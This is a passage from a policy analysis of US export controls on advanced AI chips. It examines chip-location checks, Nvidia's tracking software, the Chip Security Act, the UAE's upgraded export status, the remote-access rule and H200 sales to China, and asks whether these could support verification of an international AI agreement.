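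The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But it works only once a chip is installed and online, so it cannot reveal a diversion during shipping until the chip fails to appear. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that a capable adversary could falsify the measurement. They recommend registering each chip to a particular site and placing more servers near high-risk countries.

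### Nvidia's own checks

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free location software, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software combines signal delays with server data to assess whether chips are where they should be.

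*Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia's location tracking covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips of all makes that Epoch AI has counted. The new requirement for emerging overseas cloud providers should raise that number, but Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement doesn't seem to apply to American cloud companies, which would leave out Microsoft's data centers in the UAE.

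Nvidia will also send its own inspectors to check sites, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia knows its products and customers better than BIS does, but it would be inspecting the companies that buy its chips. A new compliance chief will report to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

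An outside check on Nvidia's findings would therefore be valuable. Fleet Intelligence can track chips for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If BIS gets the underlying measurements, it will not have to rely on Nvidia's account of where the chips are.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had diverted a chip to a country of concern.

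Under the Act, the department could choose location signals or settle for periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a company could prepare for the visit. The department could also let companies attest to where their chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

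The same article describes a dispute over whether the tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia's decision to require neoclouds to use its own software makes Foster's account easier to believe.

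*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill, and that Beijing denounced the move. The effort gained force in November. Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. He returned 11 days later.

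On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to go into the defense bill, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

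At a hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the measures, wanted every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". The Act could identify the country fairly well, but it would not show Congress what a chip was computing there.

### Who the customers are

Exporters already ask buyers for basic information, such as an address, declared affiliations and financial statements. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also trace the buyer's owners, directors and subsidiaries, and check those names against government lists such as the Entity List. Automated services can do much of this screening, but they will miss a hidden owner who is not in their data. The screening also happens before the sale, so it cannot show who is using the chips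 a year later.

The US government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). If the suspicion is correct, customer checks failed to stop a company Nvidia already did business with.

Cloud customers are harder to track than chip buyers because they can start or stop using chips without the chips moving. Their identity matters more now that BIS has set a licensing threshold for remote access by Chinese companies. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one cloud company can split its work among others. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies should share warning signs, as banks do to catch fraud.

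### What the chips are doing

Auditors of cloud capacity would use bills and system logs to work out how much computing each customer could have done. They would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used, and the running time. A customer that ran 1,000 rented H100s at half their peak speed for 90 days would have performed about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

That figure is an upper limit on what the customer could have computed. It would show that the customer could not have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips, which was the limit in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. But the figure is almost four times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The customer could have broken that limit, or it could have spent the 90 days answering questions with a finished model. Capacity audits can therefore clear small customers, but for large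 ones they can only help inspectors choose which to examine.

Software can narrow the search. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so fewer than a third of the flagged jobs would be training runs. Inspectors would still have to find out whether each training run broke a rule. Ansari also says that no one has systematically tested these classifiers against operators trying to fool them.

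Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. The H100 already has such counters, but its designers built them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the owner. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. G42's planned Common Operating Picture, which would count tokens, might provide some of this information sooner if it works as announced.

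Ansari finds that American, European and British rules on AI training have all relied on companies to report how much computing they used, with no independent technical way to check their figures. BIS therefore can't borrow a proven method from domestic regulators.

The amount of computing a customer uses would do little to reveal some dangerous uses. Avellar and Grunewald note that work on weapons of mass destruction may not need an exceptional amount. Comparing a customer's declared use with its business might still reveal a mismatch, such as a small biology laboratory renting thousands of chips.

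### What BIS can afford

The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, for all its work, not just AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not make up for the bureau's small budget and outdated technology. The scheme alleged in the Super Micro case involved $2.5 billion, more than five times the request.

BIS could plausibly inspect the large data centers regularly if their host governments cooperated. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and BIS would not need to visit those in the United States or those without controlled chips. This supports the advocates' argument for concentrating on a few large buyers. But the same estimate puts the number of data centers above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000, and BIS could visit only a small fraction of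 those.

Private auditors could do some of the work, but Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no system for accrediting them. It is also unclear how systematically BIS reviews the shipping documents it already has authority to check.

BIS can use tips and intelligence agency reports as well as inspections, so American officials may know about breaches that their inspectors missed. Neither the public nor a buyer weighing the risk of cheating can judge how often that happens.

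### Tests that would settle the question

BIS could start by publishing how many officers it has abroad, how many data centers they visited last year, how many chips they checked and how often the records were wrong. It could give totals by region without identifying a site or a customer. These numbers would show how much checking BIS did, but a low rate of problems could mean either that buyers were honest or that inspectors were easy to fool.

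Outside testers could measure how reliably inspectors detect missing chips. With the owner's permission, the testers could remove a known number of chips from a data center and see whether inspectors who had not been told noticed. One success would prove little, but 29 in a row would give about 95 percent confidence that the detection rate was above 90 percent, because a rate of 90 percent or less would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The trials would have to resemble real cheating, including attempts to mislead the inspectors.

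In the more important trial for an AI agreement, a data center would run a large training job without declaring it or moving any chips, and the testers would see whether anyone outside the building found out.

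## Whether the conditions last

Inspectors who could pass those trials would still need the right to enter a data center. In the UAE that right came largely from export licenses, and in July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licenses for G42, the main Emirati buyer. An agreement on AI would have to survive decisions like this one, because other governments would be holding back their own AI companies on the understanding that someone was still checking the data centers in Abu Dhabi.

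### The rule of July 10, 2026

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups that help determine which goods need a license. The UAE had been in D:3, the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and D:4, the group for missile concerns. AI chips sent there needed a license because it was in D:4. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS removed the country from both groups and put it in A:5, which includes South Korea, India and many European states. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other country in the Middle East has this status, not even Israel.

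On its own, the move would have let almost any buyer in the UAE import AI chips without a license. BIS instead kept the license requirement for the country as a whole and exempted the buyers it listed. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that BIS relied partly on a worldwide license requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had otherwise stopped enforcing.

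| Buyer in the UAE | License needed for advanced AI chips? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | None |
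| Everyone else, including state-owned companies that BIS has not listed | Yes | None |

A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved, so G42 could not import chips for an unapproved state-owned company. But an approved buyer can buy any number of chips, according to Eastland and King in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. G42's November 2025 license had capped its purchases at the equivalent of 35,000 chips.

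The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) objects that the press exaggerated the change, because the rule mostly widens access to license exceptions, which have their own terms. That is a fair description of the rule for military goods and satellites. For chips, however, an approved buyer needs neither a license nor an exception. The rule also adds no duty to report on the chips or admit inspectors, so a Microsoft data center in the UAE can face fewer conditions on its chips than on a thermal security camera.

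Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The new procedure does not mention the Departments of Defense and Energy, which may review ordinary license applications.

BIS announced these changes without a draft or public comment period, as export law allows, and the rule took effect the same day. BIS expected about 50 fewer license applications a year across all kinds of goods, saving $950 in paperwork. Each of those applications would have been a chance to set conditions.

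### Services rendered

Some of the reasons BIS gave concern technology: the UAE has built up its own export controls, and its authorities work with American officials to stop diversion. Others have nothing to do with chips. The Federal Register text cites the country's help against Iran and its allies, including in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. It also cites trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

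The text does not discuss how well G42 had complied with its license conditions. Humain, the Saudi company, received approval for the same number of chips on the same day in November 2025, but Saudi Arabia got no such upgrade. BIS did not indicate that G42 had complied better than Humain.

In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security described only one promise as renewed. The UAE "reaffirmed" that it would invest in the United States, including by matching its own data centers with American ones. The Bureau also praised the country's commitment to preventing diversion but listed no new duty related to it.

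The war had given the UAE more to bargain with. Sheikh Tahnoon, who is both G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, went directly to the White House after the fighting began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. As security adviser he could offer help that Washington wanted, and G42 could use any chips he got in return, though the public record does not show that he proposed such a trade.

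### What became of the earlier conditions

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing in Just Security in July 2026, argue that the security conditions on earlier shipments ended with the licenses. They add that the United States got little visible in return. The UAE seems to have made no new security commitments and no concessions on its relations with China or Russia, although Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners.

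The legal half of this argument looks right, because Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations end a license's conditions once the same goods can be exported without a license. Where all the end users are approved, the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that the Commerce Department announced for G42 therefore ended on July 10, less than eight months after they began. BIS can still penalize any breaches it finds from before July.

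Microsoft's licenses should have lost their conditions in the same way, including the "stringent technology safeguards" that the company never described. The regulation has no provision reinstating old conditions if the license requirement returns. If G42's approval lapses in April 2027, BIS could write conditions into new licenses, but it would probably need another legal basis to regulate the chips G42 had installed in the meantime.

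The BIS rule does not end private contracts. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 should still bind both companies, including the audit rights that, according to TNW, it gave Microsoft. But its known terms cover Microsoft's technology, and G42 can now buy chips directly from Nvidia. The two companies could also relax the contract without telling anyone. The agreement reportedly requires G42 to follow American regulations as they change, and those regulations became looser in July.

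G42's own monitoring systems also survive, for as long as G42 chooses to keep them. The company told Semafor in 2025 that it had built its security frameworks "specifically to meet and exceed license conditions". Those conditions no longer apply, and the July rule mentions neither the Regulated Technology Environment nor the Common Operating Picture, the planned display of where G42's chips are and who is using them. Bloomberg Government reported that the State Department, in an account of a March 2026 meeting, called the first "already operational" but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the second. G42 has a reason to continue with both because it wants BIS to extend its approval, but it would have less reason after an extension.

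### The government's defense of the rule

BIS maintains that it is still monitoring exports. It keeps an Export Control Officer in the UAE, an American official who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. It also chose the recipients by name, and eight of them are American companies whose executives it can question in the United States. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

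Some prohibitions also apply whether or not a buyer is on the list. According to Covington, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needs a license, even for a building in Abu Dhabi. An exporter also needs a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese parties, for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

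Much of American law still applies, but BIS and exporters now have much less information. An exporter's duty depends on what it knows, and G42 no longer has to send BIS the reports that might have alerted either BIS or the exporter to a problem. The officer can still ask to see a data center. G42 says its earlier licenses required it to allow inspections, but an approved buyer can now refuse without breaking a license condition, though an upcoming renewal would presumably make it reluctant to do so.

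The remaining rules were also narrower than the license conditions had been. Just Security warns that the licenses had limited Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centers, and that these limits disappeared with the licenses. The remaining ban on training for Chinese military intelligence would not stop a Chinese retailer from renting chips to train a shopping assistant. BIS introduced a broader rule on remote access in November. Neither rule limits the size of model that G42 may train for itself or for an American customer, though model size is what a treaty's verifiers would most want to know.

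Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who served in the Trump and Biden administrations, predicted that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China" and that the exports would worsen a US chip shortage. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, called the change good policy toward "an exceptional ally". Eastland and King note that G42 has tried to buy chips from Cerebras.

### The president's family

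Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the rule on the day BIS announced it, citing Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she said that President Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. A letter released by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office cites press reports of about $187 million for the family. The Senate Banking Democrats count at least ten policy actions benefiting the UAE since the purchase.

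Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who had praised G42's monitoring plans, rejected an earlier version of the charge in February. He said the charge assumed that the UAE had obtained technology otherwise unavailable to it, whereas the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW, which reported the exchange, notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct.

Even if Helberg's answer is true, it offers little assurance that the conditions will last, because a government eager to sell chips could drop the conditions without being paid to. The suspicion of corruption also makes the new arrangement less stable, because a later administration could campaign against it as a corrupt bargain and reverse it even if G42 had behaved well.

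### A promise that is cheap to break

The trouble is an example of what economists call a commitment problem. Washington would benefit if others believed it would keep up the checks for decades, but everyone can see that it will sometimes have good reasons to stop. The reasons don't have to be corrupt. Suppose that continuing a condition is worth S to the United States in security. Dropping it would bring M in chip sales and F in other favors from the buyer, such as military help or investment. A government that weighs only its own interests will keep the condition while

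S > M + F

F can change faster than the other terms. A war in the Gulf would raise it overnight without making the chips any safer. The inequality also omits the losses of any third country that relied on the checks. For example, China could restrain its own companies for five years because the US was inspecting chips in the Gulf, then learn from a Federal Register notice that the US had ended the inspections.

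A reciprocal treaty adds something to the left-hand side. If other members would answer a breach by dropping their own limits or closing their data centers to American inspectors, breaking the promise costs the United States R as well, and the condition survives while

S + R > M + F

R is close to zero under the chip rules because no other state has accepted limits in exchange. The UAE has no American reporting duty to suspend in protest. In any case, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba welcomed the change as a step forward in "decades of deep and dependable UAE-US cooperation" (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*).

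The same weakness affects buyers' behavior while the conditions are still in force. The earlier inequality, pV > G, assumed that a buyer caught cheating would lose its future deliveries. If there is only a probability r that Washington would really cut off a useful ally, the buyer complies only as long as

prV > G

In the earlier example, a buyer with $10 billion of future chips at stake and a 50% chance of getting caught had to gain more than $5 billion for cheating to be worthwhile. If the buyer thinks there is only a 25% chance that Washington would carry out its threat, that threshold falls to $1.25 billion. Better inspections raise the chance of getting caught (p) but not the chance that Washington follows through (r), and the July rule gave buyers a reason to lower their estimate of r.

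Buyers also face a commitment problem, since Washington can take chips away as suddenly as it grants them. TNW describes G42 as having made three escalating concessions: it gave up Huawei, agreed to monitoring, and benefited from the UAE's help in the war. Each earned only temporary permission. G42 is planning a five-gigawatt campus, which takes years to build, on an approval that lasts nine months. If it expected that Washington might cut it off regardless of its conduct, it would have less to lose by cheating. So the threat of a cutoff works best when Washington is certain to carry it out after a breach, and only then. US chip policy has been far less predictable than that since 2024. Washington abandoned one worldwide rule before its compliance date and withdrew a draft replacement within weeks.

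The UAE is only one case, and it had unusual advantages, including its usefulness in a war and a great deal of money to invest. A buyer without them might find its conditions harder to escape. But the countries that want the largest data centers tend to have money, energy and strategic value, so the buyers most worth inspecting are also the most likely to have something to trade. Just Security predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will ask for the same treatment.

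### Treaties end too

These conditions should be compared with a treaty that its members might leave. The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty, although it was reciprocal and each lost its flights over the other by leaving. In the inequality, R was above zero but too small to keep them in. Members of an AI treaty would be much more tempted to leave if they thought it would win them a lead in the most important technology of the period.

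A state that leaves a treaty usually has to tell the other members in advance. Open Skies required six months' notice and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three, which gives the remaining members some time to prepare or to persuade the state to stay. The July rule gave other governments no notice, and they had no right to any because Washington had never promised them that it would keep inspecting.

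Flexibility is also an advantage over a treaty. BIS can remove a company from the list, let its approval lapse or write a new rule without a vote or a conference. If a new kind of smuggling or a cheaper way to train dangerous models appears, the United States could change its terms while treaty members were still negotiating. The November rule on remote access tightened the conditions only four months after the loosening in the UAE.

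The United States can tighten or loosen its export conditions quickly. This is a good reason to use them against smuggling, where it mainly needs to protect itself and can act on what it learns, but a less persuasive reason for anyone else to rely on them. A rival deciding whether to limit its own AI for ten years has to guess what the conditions will be at the end, and it can infer little from rules that can change so quickly. Even if the chance of Washington dropping a condition were only 10 percent each year, the condition would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting the decade.

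Tightening the conditions also takes time to have its full effect, because BIS can stop new shipments at any time but cannot easily recover chips already delivered. With no cap on quantities, an approved buyer can stockpile chips while the rules are permissive, limited only by money, electricity and how many chips Nvidia will sell it. The stock would lose value as newer chips came out, but it would still be large enough to train models that a treaty might forbid.

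Congress could make some of the conditions harder to drop. The Chip Security Act would put checks for diverted chips into a statute, so BIS could loosen the details by publishing a notice but could not abolish the requirement. Such a law would bind later presidents more firmly than any license does, but another Congress could repeal it, and it would still create no obligation to other countries.

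### What April 2027 will show

The approval for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule's explanatory text says that if the two have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. It does not define the term, which could require a majority of American shareholders, a headquarters in the United States, or little more than incorporation in Delaware.

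In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 already has American shareholders, so the talks concern who would control the company. Another option was to create a new corporate entity in the United States. According to TNW's summary of the report, no one had made a final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions.

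A sale would be a new kind of condition, in which the government exchanges a set of duties about chips for a change in who owns them. Just Security argues that American ownership would give the US government greater oversight of G42, which is plausible because an American parent company would be far more exposed to American courts. TNW overstates the case when it calls ownership the only structure that does not need renewing, since BIS could remove an American-owned G42 from the list by amending the same table that now contains Amazon and Apple.

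The sale might even be a step backward for an international agreement. Once American investors owned G42, Washington would be judging an American company, so Beijing would have reason to raise q, its estimate of the chance that Washington would report a cheating site as clean.

Buyers and rivals would learn the most if G42 changed little. If BIS then let the approval expire and went back to licenses with conditions, they would see that Washington can hold a valuable ally to a published deadline, and they should raise their estimate of r. If BIS extended the approval without explanation, or accepted a company that was American only on paper, they should lower that estimate and give later deadlines less weight.

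A thorough change of ownership would be harder to interpret. It would show that the threat of losing chips can influence a company controlled by a ruling family, but not whether the US government values inspections enough to insist on them. Outsiders could judge that by whether an extension comes with published duties to report on the chips and admit inspectors.

The decision may come before April. BIS has 30 days to rule on a request and five more to notify the company, so G42 would have to apply by about March 2 to be sure of an answer in time. If the approval lapses, chips will keep arriving in the UAE because the permissions for Emirati government agencies and the eight American companies have no end date.

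## Whom the conditions bind

The eight American companies with open-ended permission to import chips into the UAE include OpenAI, Google and xAI, which train some of the most capable AI models. An agreement to limit such models would have to cover these companies' training runs wherever they took place. Export conditions do not cover runs inside the United States, because the chips used for those runs are not exported.

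### Data centers at home and in allied countries

A company that buys 100,000 chips for a data center in Texas does not need an export license, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to. The EAR does not require the company to give BIS an inventory or a customer list, or to allow a site visit.

Foreigners can use those chips too. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. On that view, a customer in Shanghai who rents chips in Texas has received no export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for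 Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Even if it became law, the act would cover only foreign users, so an American company training its own model in Texas would still not have to report anything.

American companies also get easier terms abroad. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives certain reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

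This makes sense as a way to stop smuggling, since a large American cloud company would risk too much by selling chips to a broker. But a limit on training would need the most checking at the companies with the most chips and the best researchers, and many of those companies are American.

The conditions do not bind most American allies either. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it continued to require licenses for shipments to groups of countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns (Covington, 2026). A French company buying chips for its own use in France ordinarily needs no license, so BIS cannot require it to report its training runs, whatever their size.

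### The rule on rented chips

Harbor Compute, the imaginary data center with 1,000 H100s, once considered renting 800 of them to an AI company in Shanghai. Under the position that BIS took in 2009, the rental itself needed no license. Since November 19, 2026, it probably would, because the 800 chips have a combined TPP of

800 × 15,800 = 12,640,000

and the new limit is 12,000,000. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a license requirement for sending chips to a data center that will give more than this amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China. The limit equals about 760 H100s.

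The requirement applies when the party sending the chips has "knowledge" of the planned use. That party could be Nvidia, a reseller or a data center passing chips to another company. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership, so not asking is risky. BIS will consider license applications case by case.

Two provisions make the limit harder to avoid. Data centers that share resources and balance their work across a network count as one, so an operator cannot put 500 chips in each of two connected buildings and treat them separately. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need a license, even if they took no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that companies cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made equipment containing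 only a small share of American parts.

The November limit of 12,000,000 slows the largest projects but would still allow training runs that a strict treaty would forbid. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 31 days, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban all training above that size. The same chips would need more than eight years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule.

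A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers. Splitting one training run among them would be slow and awkward, but the company could use each site for a separate model. To detect this, BIS would have to compare customer lists from all ten operators, and this rule doesn't require an operator under the limit to send one.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not consider them the same security threat. A Chinese retailer may therefore rent thousands of chips for recommendations. But the same chips could train a language model at night, and the operator's bill might look the same. Enforcing the exemption requires BIS to check what the chips compute, which is the hardest kind of check for it to make.

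Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". In May 2026, BIS said that bona fide operators acting consistently with the EAR did not have to stop their activities. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, so some operators may dispute their obligations to BIS for past business.

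The rule also contains a threat to governments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new chip license requirements or a less favorable place in the export control system. A government could face these penalties even if it has made the United States no promise about chips. This gives Washington leverage over officials who might otherwise help a local data center hide its customers, but only when Washington wants to exclude those customers.

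The first commercial effects seem large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Some of that business may return if BIS grants licenses.

### The limit returns to the UAE

When G42 no longer needed licenses for its chips, the conditions in those licenses lapsed, including whatever limits they had placed on Chinese customers. The November rule brings a limit back. The July approvals remove only some license requirements. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, note that the approvals do not override Part 744 of the EAR, which covers prohibited users and uses. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out that BIS said the same in the July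 rule.

Both law firms described the July rule months before BIS issued the remote access control. But BIS placed that control in Part 744 and applied it to data centers "wherever located", so it should bind approved Emirati buyers too. If Nvidia knows that G42 will rent the equivalent of more than 760 H100s to Chinese companies, Nvidia needs a license despite G42's approval. If G42 starts doing so later with chips it already has, G42 needs the license.

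This restores less than the July rule removed. The reported terms of Microsoft's 2024 license banned training for people from embargoed countries at any scale, while the November rule applies only from 760 H100s up. G42 also still does not have to send BIS regular reports on its customers. BIS could require such reports as a condition of a new license, but G42 would need a license only if it wanted to serve Chinese companies at scale. If it turned those customers away, it would avoid both the license and the reports. That would be a success for a policy aimed at China, but nobody would learn from it how large a model G42 was training for itself.

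The November rule may also have loosened controls on chips going to unlisted Emirati companies. In July BIS had relied partly on a leftover worldwide license requirement to control these chips, but it rescinded that requirement in November. Its summary of the new rule does not mention the UAE, so the position of those companies is less clear than it was in July.

### H200s for China

Besides the United States, China is the state that an agreement on advanced AI would most need to bind. Since January 2026, companies have been able to export some American chips there legally. In December 2025, President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent payment to the United States. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

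The January rule covers chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Beyond the laboratory tests and customer checks already described, an exporter seeking case-by-case review must show that:

- the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work
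- the total computing power of that chip model sent to China stays at or below half of what American customers have received

A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

The laboratory confirms before export that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims, but its testing cannot show what happens to them in China. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" parts of the exporter's certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The rule does not require the buyer to admit American inspectors, and it does not limit the size of a civilian training run.

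The cap on quantity limits Chinese customers to half the computing power that American customers have received from the same chip model, or a third of the combined total. If American companies had bought a million H200s, Chinese companies could buy 500,000. Those chips would finish a 10²⁶-operation training run in under five days if they could all work together at half speed. The Chinese allowance would double if American purchases did. A treaty limit would normally stay where the parties had set it, however many chips either country bought.

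Selling the chips gives Washington another financial interest in whether the sales continue. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, but they must be tested in the United States. The day after BIS issued the rule, the US government introduced a 25 percent tariff on similar chips, and Covington presumes it would apply to chips bound for China. If BIS later found that a Chinese buyer had broken its promises and stopped the sales, the Treasury would lose that revenue.

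The conditions bind a Chinese company only if it buys H200s. How many H200s China has bought under the rule is hard to establish from outside, because the US government keeps shipment records confidential. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year, but one application can cover a few chips or many thousands. Beijing may have blocked more sales than Washington did. In January 2026, according to Covington, the Chinese government reportedly told several companies that it would not approve H200 imports except in special cases, such as academic research.

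The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the sales give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and so help it build better AI models. This is hard to dispute as an argument about the American lead. For verification, though, a licensed H200 has one advantage over a smuggled one because BIS has a file naming the buyer and its declared Chinese cloud customers.

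American policy now treats the ways a Chinese company can get computing power quite differently:

| Source of computing power | US position |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips bought for use in China | License needed. BIS decides case by case if the exporter meets the January conditions. |
| Advanced chips for the company's own data center abroad | License needed. BIS presumes denial. |
| More than 12,000,000 TPP rented in a foreign data center | License needed to supply the chips. BIS decides case by case. |
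| Smaller amounts rented abroad | No license under the November rule. Bans on military and weapons uses still apply. |
| Chips rented inside the United States | BIS has not historically treated this as an export. |
| Chinese-made chips used in China | BIS has no sale to which it could attach conditions. |

BIS is more willing to consider a chip sale to a company in Beijing than to the same company's building in Malaysia, even though American officials could more easily inspect the Malaysian site.

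### Chips without a license

Much of China's computing power may have no BIS file. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to SemiAnalysis data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about 15 times the power needed for the 35,000 chips that G42's November 2025 license allowed.

If the chips were all H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million of them. A tenth of those, linked together and running at half speed, could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 16 days. The SemiAnalysis figure is one firm's estimate, and the real mix of chips would change the result, but even a third as many would be enough to train very large models.

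Chinese companies also make their own AI chips. David Feith argues that these lag well behind American ones, but slower chips can still do forbidden work if there are enough of them and enough electricity to run them. The foreign direct product rule may give the United States a legal claim over such chips. But a Chinese chipmaker selling to a Chinese cloud company does not ask BIS for permission, so BIS has no opportunity to require reports or inspections.

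The November rule may increase the number of these chips because it makes it harder for designers in China and other restricted countries to have advanced chips made by foreign factories. BIS presumes that such chips are controlled data center chips, and the rule leaves fewer ways to prove otherwise. This gives the US government more oversight of Chinese designers that still use foreign factories, but it loses oversight of those that switch to Chinese ones.

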